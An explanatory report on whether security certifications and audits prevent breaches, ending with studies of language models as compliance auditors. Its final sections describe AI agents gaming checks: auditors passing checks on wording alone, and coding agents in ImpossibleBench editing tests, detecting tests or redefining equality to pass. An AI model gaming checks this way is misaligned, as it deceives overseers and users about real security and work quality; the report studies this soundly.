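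Assessors seem to fail very few applicants. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2025), a brochure, gives a failure rate of 1.1%. If certified organisations are safer, it must therefore be because safer organisations apply or because applicants improve their security to pass.

A hospital choosing between two payroll suppliers can use the certificate even if certification doesn't prevent breaches. In the example above, picking a certified supplier cuts the hospital's risk from 9.8% to 3.6%, because the certificate identifies the careful companies. A government deciding whether to make certificates compulsory needs to know whether certification itself reduces breaches. If all 1,000 companies in the example had to get one, their breach rate would be 9.2%, the same as before the certificate existed, and the hospital could no longer use the certificate to choose a supplier.

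Cyber Essentials has already moved partly in that direction. In DSIT's evaluation, 35% of certificate holders said they first applied mainly because government contracts required it. Some of these companies may not be especially careful, so it is harder to explain the insurance figure by saying that careful companies choose to get certified. For the same reason, the certificate is a weaker sign that a company is careful.

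### Does the independently tested certificate do better?

Comparing the basic certificate with Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds a technical audit, would be a good way to find out whether closer examination matters. The scheme is large enough, with 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, according to the NCSC brochure. But the published claims figures combine the two levels. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because organisations that volunteer for the harder test may already be more careful, and large companies hold a bigger share of Plus certificates than of basic ones.

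The nearest thing to evidence comes from St James's Place, a financial company that asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get the Plus certificate. Its head of cyber security reported about 80% fewer security incidents and credited the scheme's controls. The selection effect should be smaller here than in the insurance data, since the businesses did not volunteer. However, the company gives no incident counts, no dates and no comparison with similar businesses outside the network. It probably also changed other things, such as its email filtering or staff training, and may have acted after an unusually bad year, either of which could explain part of the drop.

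### Hospitals before and after a declaration

American hospitals allow a more careful comparison. The US introduced "meaningful use" standards to encourage electronic health records and better protection for them. Researchers studied what happened to data breaches at hospitals that formally attested to meeting the standards.

They first used matching to deal with selection. They used each hospital's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to attest, then compared hospitals that had attested with others that had been about equally likely to but hadn't. Next, they compared how the number of breaches changed over time in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected all hospitals equally, such as a nationwide wave of attacks, cancels out.

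The results varied with the kind of breach. Breaches by outsiders fell soon after a hospital attested to the first stage of the standards, but did not fall further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Deliberate breaches by staff showed no link with attestation.

The early rise in accidents may have come from the new software. Staff learning a records system will sometimes send a file to the wrong person, and a hospital with electronic logs may notice accidents it would have missed on paper. The main difficulty with using the study as evidence about certificates is that hospitals attested at about the time they were changing how they handled records, so the effect of certification is hard to separate from the effect of the new system. Matching also accounts only for characteristics the researchers could measure, and those probably didn't include how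 seriously a hospital's managers took security.

Angst, Block and colleagues examine that missing factor in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, a study of more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They distinguish substantive adoption, in which an organisation builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it does just enough to look respectable. They compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm sticker in the window and no alarm. A hospital adopting security symbolically might encrypt its wireless network with an outdated method that attackers can break, or buy a security product without connecting it to its other systems.

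The researchers expected hospitals with more security technology to have fewer breaches, but found no such direct effect. The technology did reduce breaches over time at hospitals they classed as substantive adopters. It was less effective at symbolic adopters, which were more likely to have a breach. Averaging over both groups hid the benefit. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, non-teaching hospitals that were for-profit or faith-based and belonged to small chains.

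This would explain how two hospitals can own the same products and satisfy the same checks with very different results. But Angst and colleagues did not visit the hospitals to see how they used their technology, and they acknowledge that no direct measure of symbolic adoption exists. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the years, with characteristics such as size and ownership helping to predict each hospital's group. They then interpreted the groups as symbolic and substantive adopters. Since breaches helped define the groups, it is unsurprising that one group had more of them. Small hospitals in small chains may also have less money and fewer specialists, which would produce the same pattern even if none of them were adopting technology for show.

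### Frameworks for a whole organisation

There is less evidence on wider frameworks. Tadesse, Walton and Zhang (2026), in *COSO Framework Adoption and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied companies that moved from the 1992 edition of COSO, a framework for internal controls, mainly over financial reporting, to the 2013 edition. These companies had a lower risk of a breach for up to three years afterwards. They also got better at evaluating their controls and identified serious IT weaknesses before a breach occurred.

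The second finding suggests that a framework could help companies look for weaknesses in a more organised way and find them in time. But companies that adopt a new framework promptly may be better managed in general, so the selection effect applies here too. Adopting a framework is also different from passing an audit, since a company can adopt COSO and then fail an audit against it.

DSIT's evaluation surveyed 53 organisations that held an ISO 27001 certificate but had never been through Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% (about 22 organisations) said they met only some of the five basic Cyber Essentials controls. Some may have had good substitutes for the missing controls. Still, an ISO 27001 certificate may not mean that an organisation takes basic precautions such as installing updates promptly.

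### Do better auditors prevent breaches?

*Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) comes closer to showing cause and effect by examining what happens to a company when its existing auditor improves. It covers US public companies from 2005 onwards. This is a different Liu from the one who predicted breaches from misconfigurations. The audits are ordinary audits of company accounts, carried out by people, and aren't intended to prevent breaches.

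They could help anyway, because auditors have to test the computer systems that produce the accounts. If an unauthorised person can alter sales records, the sales figures can't be trusted. Auditors therefore examine who has access to a system, how the company approves changes to it and whether backups work. They may also test the personnel system, which holds data that thieves want, to verify what the company spends on wages. If they find a weakness in one system, the company may look for it in others.

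#### The staggered inspections

The study's simplest comparison is between companies with and without a reported weakness in their internal controls. With size, industry and several other characteristics held constant, companies without one were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a breach in a given year. That is a large difference, since the average likelihood was 1.2%. It is the study's most direct evidence that a clean result predicts fewer breaches, but it doesn't show that the audit prevented any. Some of the link may exist because a breach can cause an auditor to report a weakness.

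To isolate the effect of the audit, Liu used inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors. PCAOB inspectors review auditors' work, including their tests of clients' IT controls, and earlier research had found that auditors test controls more rigorously after an inspection. The PCAOB could not inspect every auditor at once, so first inspections took place in different years. Clients of auditors not yet inspected could therefore serve as a comparison group.

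In an invented example, auditors A and B each have 1,000 clients, and 12 clients of each have a breach in the first year. The regulator then inspects A but not B. Two years later, the number of clients with a breach has fallen to 10 for A and risen to 14 for B. If A's clients would otherwise have followed the same trend as B's, 14 of them would have had a breach, so the inspection lowered the breach rate by 4 per 1,000 clients, or 0.4 percentage points.

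The real analysis does this for many auditors at once, using 55,827 yearly company records. It follows each company only while it keeps the same auditor, so a company that switches to a better auditor after a security scare doesn't count as evidence that inspections work. PCAOB officials also told Liu that they did not consider data breaches when deciding whom to inspect.

| What changed | Change in the yearly chance of a breach | Statistical significance |
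|---|---|---|
| The auditor had its first inspection | −0.4 points | 10% level only |
| Another of the auditor's clients, in a different state, had a breach | −0.7 points | 1% level |
| The same, with clients in the same state included | −1.5 points | 10% level only |
| The company moved to one of the four biggest auditors | −0.9 points | 5% level |
| The company left one of the four biggest auditors | +0.2 points | not significant |

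After an auditor's first inspection, its clients were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a breach. Liu calls this a reduction of about 20%, but it is a third of the paper's average breach rate of 1.2%. The 20% seems to come from an earlier version of the research. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?* (2020), found the same 0.4-point drop but gave the average breach rate as about 2%.

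#### How far to trust the result

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to roughly no effect. The estimate also rests on few cases, because only about 9% of the yearly records date from before an auditor's first inspection. At the average rate, those roughly 5,000 records would include about 60 breaches. The true number is probably lower, since most of the auditors inspected late were small and had smaller clients, which had fewer breaches. For those clients, a fall of 0.4 percentage points would be more than a third of the original risk, which is a lot to expect from an indirect effect of a financial audit.

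A more serious problem is that breaches began to fall one period before the inspection. Liu attributes this to companies strengthening their controls in advance because they expected tougher audits. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if breach rates in the two groups of companies were already diverging for an unrelated reason, in which case the comparison could not show the inspection's effect.

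Partly because of these limits, Liu ran a second test, based on the idea that an auditor may examine its other clients more carefully after one has a breach. Liu looked at the auditor's clients in other states, which were less likely to have learned from the breach directly. Their chance of a breach fell by 0.7 points, and the effect took at least two years to appear.

This result is statistically stronger, but it depends on how the analysis treats local conditions. When Liu accounted for year-to-year changes within each state, the estimate grew to 1.8 points but became so uncertain that chance could easily explain it. The 1.5-point figure in the table is also odd because it exceeds the average breach rate of 1.2%. Either these companies started with a much higher risk than average, or the estimate is too rough to take literally.

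Selection seems to matter here too. Among companies that changed auditors, risk fell by 0.9 points for those that joined one of the four biggest firms and hardly changed for those that left one. If only the auditor's quality mattered, leaving should raise risk by about as much as joining lowers it. Companies that move to a big auditor are probably improving in other ways at the same time.

The thesis also examines auditors that had a client correct its published accounts. Their other clients later had 0.7 points fewer data breaches. This result is harder to attribute to clients learning from each other, because a correction to one company's accounts gives other companies no warning about cyber attacks. A change in the auditors' work is a more plausible cause.

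Liu also asked 36 practitioners, including 11 accounting firm partners, how audits might prevent breaches. They said auditors pass on useful information about weak systems, and companies tighten their controls because they know an auditor will look. The data offer mixed support. An auditor's other clients reported more control weaknesses after it had learned from one client's breach, as expected if the auditor was looking harder, but they did not report significantly more after an inspection.

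Only a quarter of the breaches in the data were hacks or malware. The rest included lost laptops, misplaced paper files and messages sent to the wrong person, and the reduction was slightly larger for these than for hacks. Better auditing may therefore have done more to reduce carelessness than to stop attackers. Both risks matter to a hospital worried about its staff's bank details, but they call for different checks.

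*Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025), the version published in *Management Science*, reaches the same conclusion. It uses inspections that found deficiencies in auditors' IT work, which is a more direct test than counting every first inspection, so its estimates may differ from the 2023 estimates.

### Holding a certificate and being examined well

Together, the studies give customers some reason to prefer a certified supplier, mainly because careful companies are more likely to have a certificate. That reason gets weaker as certificates become compulsory or easy to obtain. If AI auditors make audits much cheaper, more of the careless companies will be able to afford one, and a pass will be weaker evidence that a company is careful. This prediction follows from the selection effect, but none of the studies tests it.

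A thorough audit could reduce breaches even if every company had to undergo one, because it finds flaws that the company then repairs. Liu's results support this idea but don't establish it. The companies in that study received the same kind of audit opinion before and after the regulator inspected their auditors, so a customer comparing the two opinions could not have told which audit was more careful.

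## How can a system pass every check and still be insecure?

Even an honest and careful auditor can pass an insecure system. The framework may omit a precaution or require a harmful one. The audit may not cover the machine that gets attacked. A setting may be written down but not take effect, or somebody may change it after the audit. A system can also score high despite a few failures that together let an attacker in. The evidence for these problems comes from audits by people, but the problems don't depend on who does the audit, so an AI auditor that works through the same checks would have them too.

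### Gaps in the framework

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked what could go wrong at an organisation that followed a framework to the letter. They chose three documents that affect nearly everyone in the United States: Publication 1075, the tax authority's rules for agencies that hold federal tax data; version 3.2 of PCI DSS; and CIP 007-6, the part of the electric grid's security rules that covers system management.

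Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience read the documents line by line, with at least three on each. They logged problems independently and dropped any they could not all agree on. They then rated how likely each problem was to occur and how much damage it would do, and combined the two ratings into a risk level. Four outside experts who worked with the frameworks reviewed a third of the results.

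| Framework | Requirements | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 of 20 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 of 20 |
| CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 36 of 49 |

"Confirmed" means an expert had seen the problem or its effects in a real organisation. The experts called another ten problems plausible and rejected three.

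Publication 1075 describes how to restore backups after an attack but doesn't require anyone to check them first, so technicians could follow the procedure exactly and restore the intruder's access. It also required organisations to expire passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages staff to write the new ones down near their desks. An auditor applying that rule would have to fail an organisation that followed the safer policy of not forcing regular password changes.

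Outdated text was part of the trouble. About half of the problems in Publication 1075 were in a section copied from an old edition of a NIST catalogue, which NIST had since updated twice. The researchers also had difficulty reporting the problems. They tried to reach the tax authority nine times in three months and got only automated replies. The federal office that handles software vulnerabilities told them it could register only flaws in specific software.

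The 148 problems are expert judgements about a text, and nobody has matched them with breaches. The experts saw mostly the high-risk ones, so their 36 confirmations can't be extended to the 99 they never reviewed. The researchers also read each document on its own. The grid expert, who had helped write the CIP rules, thought the problems were less likely than the researchers did because other CIP documents address some of the same issues. That may be why he confirmed only one.

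But all four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, which is how the researchers read them. When the two New York City officials rejected a problem in Publication 1075, they did so because the city did more than the publication required, such as encrypting whole tax records. An organisation that did only the minimum would not have had that protection.

### A machine outside the audit

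PCI DSS 3.2 applied only to the part of a network that held card data. Stevens and colleagues point out that a company could pass with no security controls anywhere else.

Suppose a shop keeps its tills and its office computers on separate network segments. An employee opens a malicious attachment, and an intruder takes over an office computer that no auditor has looked at. The intruder can then try to reach the tills' segment, for example by "VLAN hopping", which bypasses the boundary that network equipment maintains between segments. The researchers thought this would be rare, because several things have to go wrong together, but that the damage would be critical. They later heard that version 4, then in preparation, would extend the rules to the whole network.

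Audits also miss machines that nobody remembers. Publication 1075 required an inventory of devices but no comparison between the devices that should be on the network and those that are. If a server is missing from the inventory, no check will run on it. Staff can also make the opposite mistake, finding an intruder's device on the network and listing it as legitimate. New York City had software that alerted its security staff whenever a new device joined the network, but the framework did not require it.

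### A setting that is not in force

The root-login rule is a documented example, because a smaller settings file can override the `no` that a scanner finds in the main one. Asking the server for its effective setting catches this mistake, but trying the forbidden action is a stronger test. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, also distinguishes between a setting and its effect. In the firewall example in its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the provider must first show that rules for blocking traffic are in place, and then that the firewall is actually blocking traffic, for instance with counts of what it blocked and what it let through. Blocking rules can be in place without taking effect because many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so a broad "allow" near the top cancels a "block" further down.

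The equivalent test for the SSH rule is to attempt a root login from another machine and check that the server refuses it. Even this test can miss a problem, because a server can refuse root logins from the auditor's address but accept them from a backup server's.

### Changes after the audit

FedRAMP (2026) defines *drift* as changes that move a system away from its "intended and assessed state". Small changes add up quickly. Suppose a company has 200 settings and each has a 0.1% chance of changing in any given week. After 26 weeks, the expected number of changed settings is

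200 × (1 − 0.999²⁶) ≈ 5.1

If the changes are independent, the chance that all 200 settings are still as the auditor found them is 0.999⁵²⁰⁰, or about half a percent. Real changes tend to cluster, because one upgrade can reset a dozen settings at once, and some are improvements. But a company that changes nothing for six months is probably not installing updates.

Companies also tend to be unusually secure on the day of the audit. A PCI DSS assessor told Stevens and colleagues that organisations often put off repairs, then assign one or two employees to them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. PCI DSS 3.2 required companies to correct the flaws that a penetration test found but set no deadline. A company could therefore learn of a serious flaw in January, repair it in November and pass in December, even though an attacker could have used the flaw for ten months.

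### A high score with failures in the wrong place

A score such as "98% compliant" counts every check equally, but an attacker needs only one way in.

Suppose company A passes 247 of 250 checks, or 98.8%. Its three failures are all on one server, which accepts SSH connections from anywhere on the internet, lets root log in with a password, and never blocks an address after wrong guesses. An attacker's program can keep trying passwords until one works. Company B passes only 200 checks, or 80%, because 50 of its office computers don't show the required legal warning at login. The missing warnings don't help an attacker. Company A looks much safer by score, even though its failures could let an attacker in.

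Now suppose company A's three failures are on three different servers. Only one server accepts connections from the internet, and it refuses root logins and blocks repeated guesses. The score is still 98.8%, but this attack no longer works. The score doesn't show which failures share a machine or what an attacker could reach from there.

Weighting the checks by severity doesn't solve this, because categories such as DISA's rate each flaw separately. DISA puts root login in the middle category, even though it is part of an easy way into company A's server. Somebody has to think through the attack, as a penetration tester does, to find the combination of flaws.

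### The Target breach

The American retailer Target is the best-known example of a company breached while listed as compliant. According to Stevens and colleagues, auditors certified Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November.

The dates fit several explanations. Something may have changed in the two months between them, the attackers may have used a machine or method that PCI DSS didn't cover, or the auditors may have missed a violation. If the auditors missed a violation, the pass was false, and the fault lay with the audit, not the framework.

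A single breach at a compliant company refutes the claim that compliant companies cannot be breached. Defenders of a framework can always reply that the company must have broken some rule by the time of the attack. That will usually be true of a large company, but if they say it after every breach, no breach could count against the framework.

The Target case can't show how often certified companies have breaches, or whether they have them more or less often than other companies. If 10 of 1,000 certified retailers had a breach each year, compared with 50 of 1,000 uncertified ones, there would be ten cases like Target every year, but certification would still be a sign of lower risk. People also remember Target partly because it was large and certified, while certified retailers that avoid breaches rarely make the news.

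### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If Goodhart's law holds for audits, the share of checks a company passes will be a worse guide to its security once contracts and fines depend on it, because companies will find ways to pass more checks without becoming safer.

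Goodhart's law explains only part of the gap between passing checks and being secure. If a company ran the checks privately and showed the results only to its own engineers, nobody would gain from a high score. Its framework would still go out of date, and it could still forget a server, misread the order in which its settings files apply, let its settings drift after each review, and add up failures of unequal severity as if they were equal. All five problems can occur without pressure to pass, though that pressure makes some of them worse.

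Drift is the clearest example, because the inspection itself causes the rush of repairs before it. Scope is another example. Stevens and colleagues cite organisations that rearranged their networks and teams to reduce the number of systems an auditor could examine. Isolating sensitive data is also good security, so whether this is a trick depends on whether anybody protects the systems left outside. Scores also become less informative, because a team with one week left before an audit can raise its score fastest by repairing whatever is easiest.

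Flaws in a framework can also give companies under pressure a reason to do less. Two items in PCI DSS 3.2, one on wireless scanning and one on automated monitoring, required extra checks only if a company already had the control. Companies without the control passed automatically, so adding it introduced a chance of failing. The researchers rated this a low risk because these two controls matter little. The problem is more serious in the grid rules, where fines can reach $1 million a day and the regulator imposes them even when a company reports its own violation. The grid expert thought this discouraged companies from looking for flaws beyond the required minimum, since anything they found could lead to a fine.

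Settings that don't take effect have the least to do with Goodhart's law, because they are usually honest mistakes. The exception is when someone adds the line a scanner looks for just to pass the check.

### In defence of checklists

Checklists are still useful. Many attacks rely on basic weaknesses such as stolen passwords and excessive permissions, and a list is a good way to make sure that someone has dealt with them on every machine. A failed check is also more informative than a passed one, because a server that accepts root logins from the internet has a definite weakness, while refusing them closes only one of many routes for an attacker.

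Checklists also let a hospital compare two payroll suppliers on the same questions, and let a second auditor repeat a check to see whether the answer is the same. An expert's general impression of a supplier may cover more, but it is harder to compare or challenge.

Companies can do more for security than a checklist requires. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes compliance programmes as a baseline of minimum security to which organisations add their own measures. New York City, for example, added device alerts and a board that reviewed every proposed change to its systems. The 2020 study counted the frameworks' problems but not their benefits, and it recommended better-written requirements and rewards for companies that exceed them. However, a customer who sees only a pass can't tell whether a supplier stopped at the minimum.

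### Continuous checking and FedRAMP 20x

An obvious remedy for yearly audits going out of date is to have software repeat the checks continuously. The largest official attempt at this is FedRAMP 20x, which the US government announced in March 2025. The older FedRAMP process relied mainly on written plans, but 20x requires cloud providers to show measured results for a list of "Key Security Indicators".

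The programme is still small. FedRAMP received 26 complete applications in its first pilot and reviewed only 13 of them during that phase (*20x Phase 1 Recap*). Rules for the full programme followed on 24 June 2026. Certificates now come in four classes, from A (the least assurance) to D (the most). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that the AI company Perplexity had received the first full Class C certificate. Class C is the closest to the old "moderate" level. Seven products had Class A certificates, and nearly 100 more had begun the process. About 26 others, including ChatGPT, held pilot certificates in Class B or C. Nobody yet had a full certificate in Class B or D. FedRAMP (2026) had published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot on 15 October. It is too early to say whether certified services have fewer breaches.

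Frequent checking helps most with drift. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, part of the pilot rules, required providers to check their machines at least every seven days, or every three at the stricter level. In the example of the 200 settings, an average of about five are wrong at any moment if the company corrects them once a year. If it checks them every week and fixes any errors immediately, the average falls to about 0.1.

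That improvement depends on how often the checks run and how quickly somebody acts on the results. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), the current list, requires providers to review their configuration for drift "persistently", which FedRAMP defines as repeatedly over a long period, possibly at irregular intervals and with interruptions. Two providers could therefore satisfy the same indicator and leave a dangerous change in place for very different lengths of time.

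The rules should also catch many settings that are not in force. Assessors must examine how a safeguard works at a technical level, and FedRAMP tells them not to simply review documents or screenshots. For Class C, an independent assessment must cover every indicator at least once a year.

One indicator calls for inventories that software generates in real time from authoritative sources, so a new server should appear without anyone having to remember to add it. This improves scope only partly, because a machine missing from those sources will also be missing from the inventory.

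20x reduces one risk from gaps in the framework but adds another. Providers largely define and justify their own security methods, according to *Time for a Change* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This makes the government less likely to impose an outdated method on everyone, but a provider can now leave something important out of its own plan, and an assessor has to notice the omission. The provider may also prefer measurements that are easy to do well on, which brings back the problem of Goodhart's law.

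If Company A's checks ran every hour instead of once a year, it would still score 98.8%, and the score would be just as misleading. One indicator covers whether providers limit how far an intruder could move from one machine to another. That is closer to how attackers work, but somebody still has to judge whether the limits are good enough.

If an automated check looks in the wrong file, running it every three days produces about 120 false passes a year, and a customer may mistake them for a long record of good security. The value of that record depends on how carefully someone examined the check. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) addresses this by requiring verification that the automation is "accurate and sufficient".

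FedRAMP forbids using generative AI to produce deterministic telemetry, a category of evidence made up of factual, reproducible data taken straight from a system. An AI agent's statement that a server refuses root logins therefore doesn't count as deterministic telemetry, though the server's own output can.

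## Do AI auditors aim at passing checks rather than at security?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether AI auditors aim at passing checks rather than at security. Some language models that judge compliance accept a mere mention of a safeguard as proof that it is in place, as an auditor who only wanted checks to pass would. Others reject controls that meet the requirements. Either mistake can also come from a lack of skill, and the existing studies mostly don't show which is the cause.

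Here, an AI auditor aims at passing checks if its verdicts follow a check's wording even when the result doesn't reflect the system's security. This definition concerns only the auditor's behavior. For example, the payroll supplier passes the root-login check although its administrators share one powerful account with a guessable password. An auditor aiming at checks would record only the pass, while one aiming at security would record the pass and also report the shared account.

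### Three possible causes

Training is one possible reason an AI auditor might aim at passing checks rather than at security. Nie and colleagues list fine-tuning on solved tasks and storing records of earlier sessions among the ways that security agents learn. If a developer trains an agent on past audits, and the past auditors overlooked some kind of flaw, the agent learns that companies with that flaw pass. Suppose 20 of 100 controls have real flaws and the past auditor reported 15 of them. An agent that copies the auditor's verdicts agrees with the auditor on all 100 controls but misses five flaws, while an agent that finds all 20 flaws agrees on only 95. A developer who chooses the agent that agrees most with past audits therefore chooses the worse auditor.

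The problem could also come from the agent's instructions, if they prioritize speed and completed reports. An agent told to check 200 controls by the evening would best follow such instructions by accepting the first plausible document for each one.

Finally, the agent may settle for evidence that satisfies the wording of a check. Asked whether the supplier tests its backups, it might accept a policy that says "we test our backups every quarter" without looking for the record of a test.

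An agent may also miss flaws because it lacks the skill to find them. For example, it may not understand that a `Match` block in the SSH settings overrides the general rule. A researcher can check for this by asking the agent about the flaw directly. If it can explain how an attacker would use the shared account but passed the supplier anyway, it had the skill. The researcher can then change one thing at a time, by using the same model without the training on past verdicts, relaxing the deadline, or requiring a test record for each control. If the misses disappear after a change, that change points to the cause.

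### How well do language models judge compliance?

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models judge compliance with the Act as legal experts do. The researchers used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, some compliant and some not. Three people from a team of six law students, graduates and lawyers scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten models scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each score with the median of the three experts' scores.

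| Model | Same score as the experts | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| o3 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |

Five of the ten models were too lenient more often than too strict, and the other five were too strict more often, so the models had no common bias towards a pass. Most errors were small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The experts also differed, with one tending to score about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high. By comparison, GPT-4o was on average 0.46 points too lenient.

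Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, ran a test closer to the payroll supplier's audit. They gave three sets of real security policies to eight models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The models had to say whether the policies covered each of the 93 controls in ISO 27002, the catalogue of safeguards that accompanies ISO 27001. Certified auditors had already answered the same questions.

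The best model, a version of Granite 4.1, had a balanced accuracy of 75%. This is the average of its accuracy on the controls that the auditors passed and on those they failed, so guessing would score 50%. Its other published scores imply that it passed about 92% of the controls that the auditors passed, but also about 42% of those they failed. The same calculation implies that Mistral passed about 90% of the controls that the auditors failed.

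Muth and Margraf (2026), in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, found errors in the opposite direction. They built a team of agents for IT-Grundschutz, the German government's security framework, and tested it on RecPlast, a manufacturer that the German security agency invented as a worked example. The agency's answer key covers 3,497 requirements and marks 82% of them as met. The best model, GPT-4.1, matched the key on 32%, whereas an auditor that always answered "yes" would have matched it on 82%. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, compared with 97 times in the key.

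Muth and Margraf conclude that the agents could not distinguish a mention of a safeguard from proof that the company had put it in place. But some of the answers counted as errors may have been sound judgements, because RecPlast has no servers to inspect and a careful auditor who finds no proof in the documents shouldn't answer "yes" either.

*AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) reports the highest accuracy on a security framework. Its system, PACE, labels each of 1,007 controls from a NIST catalogue as fully, partly or not covered by an organisation's policies. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PACE matched experts' labels on 91% of the controls at one organisation and 85% at another. Four small models given the same prompts matched only 35% to 52% at the first organisation, so the gap comes from the models' ability rather than their instructions.

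In all four studies, models judged whether documents satisfied requirements. None had a model log in to a server or work out whether an attack would succeed, so an auditor could get a perfect score on any of them and still show only that the paperwork meets the requirements, not that the system is secure. Stronger models have come out since, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. A short search found no similar test on SOC 2 or PCI DSS.

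### Verdicts that don't depend on the rule

An auditor that aims at passing checks must at least use the text of those checks. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They gave five models about 3,900 cases from 20 fields, including data protection, finance and cybersecurity, each with the rule that applied to it. They then kept each case the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another field, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not".

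When given the real rule, the four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases. Yet across all five models, deleting the rule changed only 5% of verdicts, reversing it changed 7%, and swapping it for another changed 8%.

The likely reason is that most cases were easy. If a company sold its customers' medical records without asking them, a model can answer "violation" without seeing the rule. Deleting the rule changed the general-purpose models' accuracy by no more than four points. For each of these models, the researchers also picked out the 94 to 187 cases in which deleting the rule had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In those cases, swapping the rule changed at least 73% of the verdicts. This is partly circular, because the model had already reacted to a missing rule in every selected case, but it does show that the models can use a rule when the case alone doesn't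 determine the verdict. The standard prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the deciding clause was sometimes missing.

A model may therefore base its verdict on what violations usually look like in its training data, rather than on the check or the system's security. The AI Act results are also consistent with this. When Marino and colleagues withheld the text of the law from GPT-4o, its agreement with the experts fell only from 0.775 to 0.654, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Muth and Margraf's agents reported connections that are common between computer systems but absent from RecPlast's documents, such as a web server's link to a particular type of database. An auditor that works this way would do well on familiar flaws but badly on an unusual network or a new requirement.

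### Which cause fits the errors?

None of these studies trained a model on past auditors' verdicts, so they can't show whether such a model would miss the same problems the auditors missed. But they score models by agreement with experts or an answer key, and a developer who tunes a product to raise that score risks teaching it to repeat any oversights in those answers. Work on automatic repair defines success by the checks themselves. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) tested language models on faulty settings for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It counted a repair as correct once the settings file was valid and the scanners stopped flagging it. A model trained towards that goal could learn to stop the warnings without removing the danger.

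Instructions affect an AI auditor's verdicts. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair", its average leniency fell from 0.46 points to 0.13. But its average error rose from 0.56 points to 0.64, and it became worse at ranking the excerpts from least to most compliant. The harsh prompt mainly lowered the scores and did not make the model better at finding violations. None of the studies rewarded speed or completed reports, so the effect of those rewards on an AI auditor is unknown.

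Earlier work in the same session may also affect how strict an AI auditor is. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that models checking mathematical solutions became more lenient after earlier rounds of audit and repair. If that carries over to security audits, an agent could be more lenient on the last control than on the first.

The idea that agents merely match words has the most support. Negi and colleagues put the ISO requirement next to the company's policy in their prompt, and many models quoted the requirement as if it came from the policy. One model reported that a policy covered data masking when the policy never mentioned it.

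Saha and Shukla ran the same model in two ways, which helps to distinguish a habit of stopping at the first match from an inability to recognise partial coverage. In a one-step version, the model judged coverage, listed the gaps and wrote recommendations at once. In PACE, it first decided whether the evidence was complete and looked for gaps only if it was not. The F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and misses, was 65% at both organisations with the one-step version. With PACE, it rose to 89% at one and 82% at the other. For example, a policy might say that managers review access rights regularly but not which managers or how often. The one-step version could take this for full coverage, although the same model could recognise partial coverage when it considered that question separately. However, the one-step version may have made such mistakes because three tasks at once overloaded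 it, rather than because it stopped at the first match.

Some AI auditors might give a wordy policy too much credit. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five models preferred the longer of two responses even when the extra text was padding. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one. The test did not use audit evidence, so the result may not apply to audits.

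### Reward hacking in coding tasks

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Most evidence of it comes from coding and other technical tasks, so it applies only indirectly to AI auditors.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents a written specification and tests that contradicted it. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated.

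On realistic software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks where one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of tasks where two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems where one test expected a wrong answer. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

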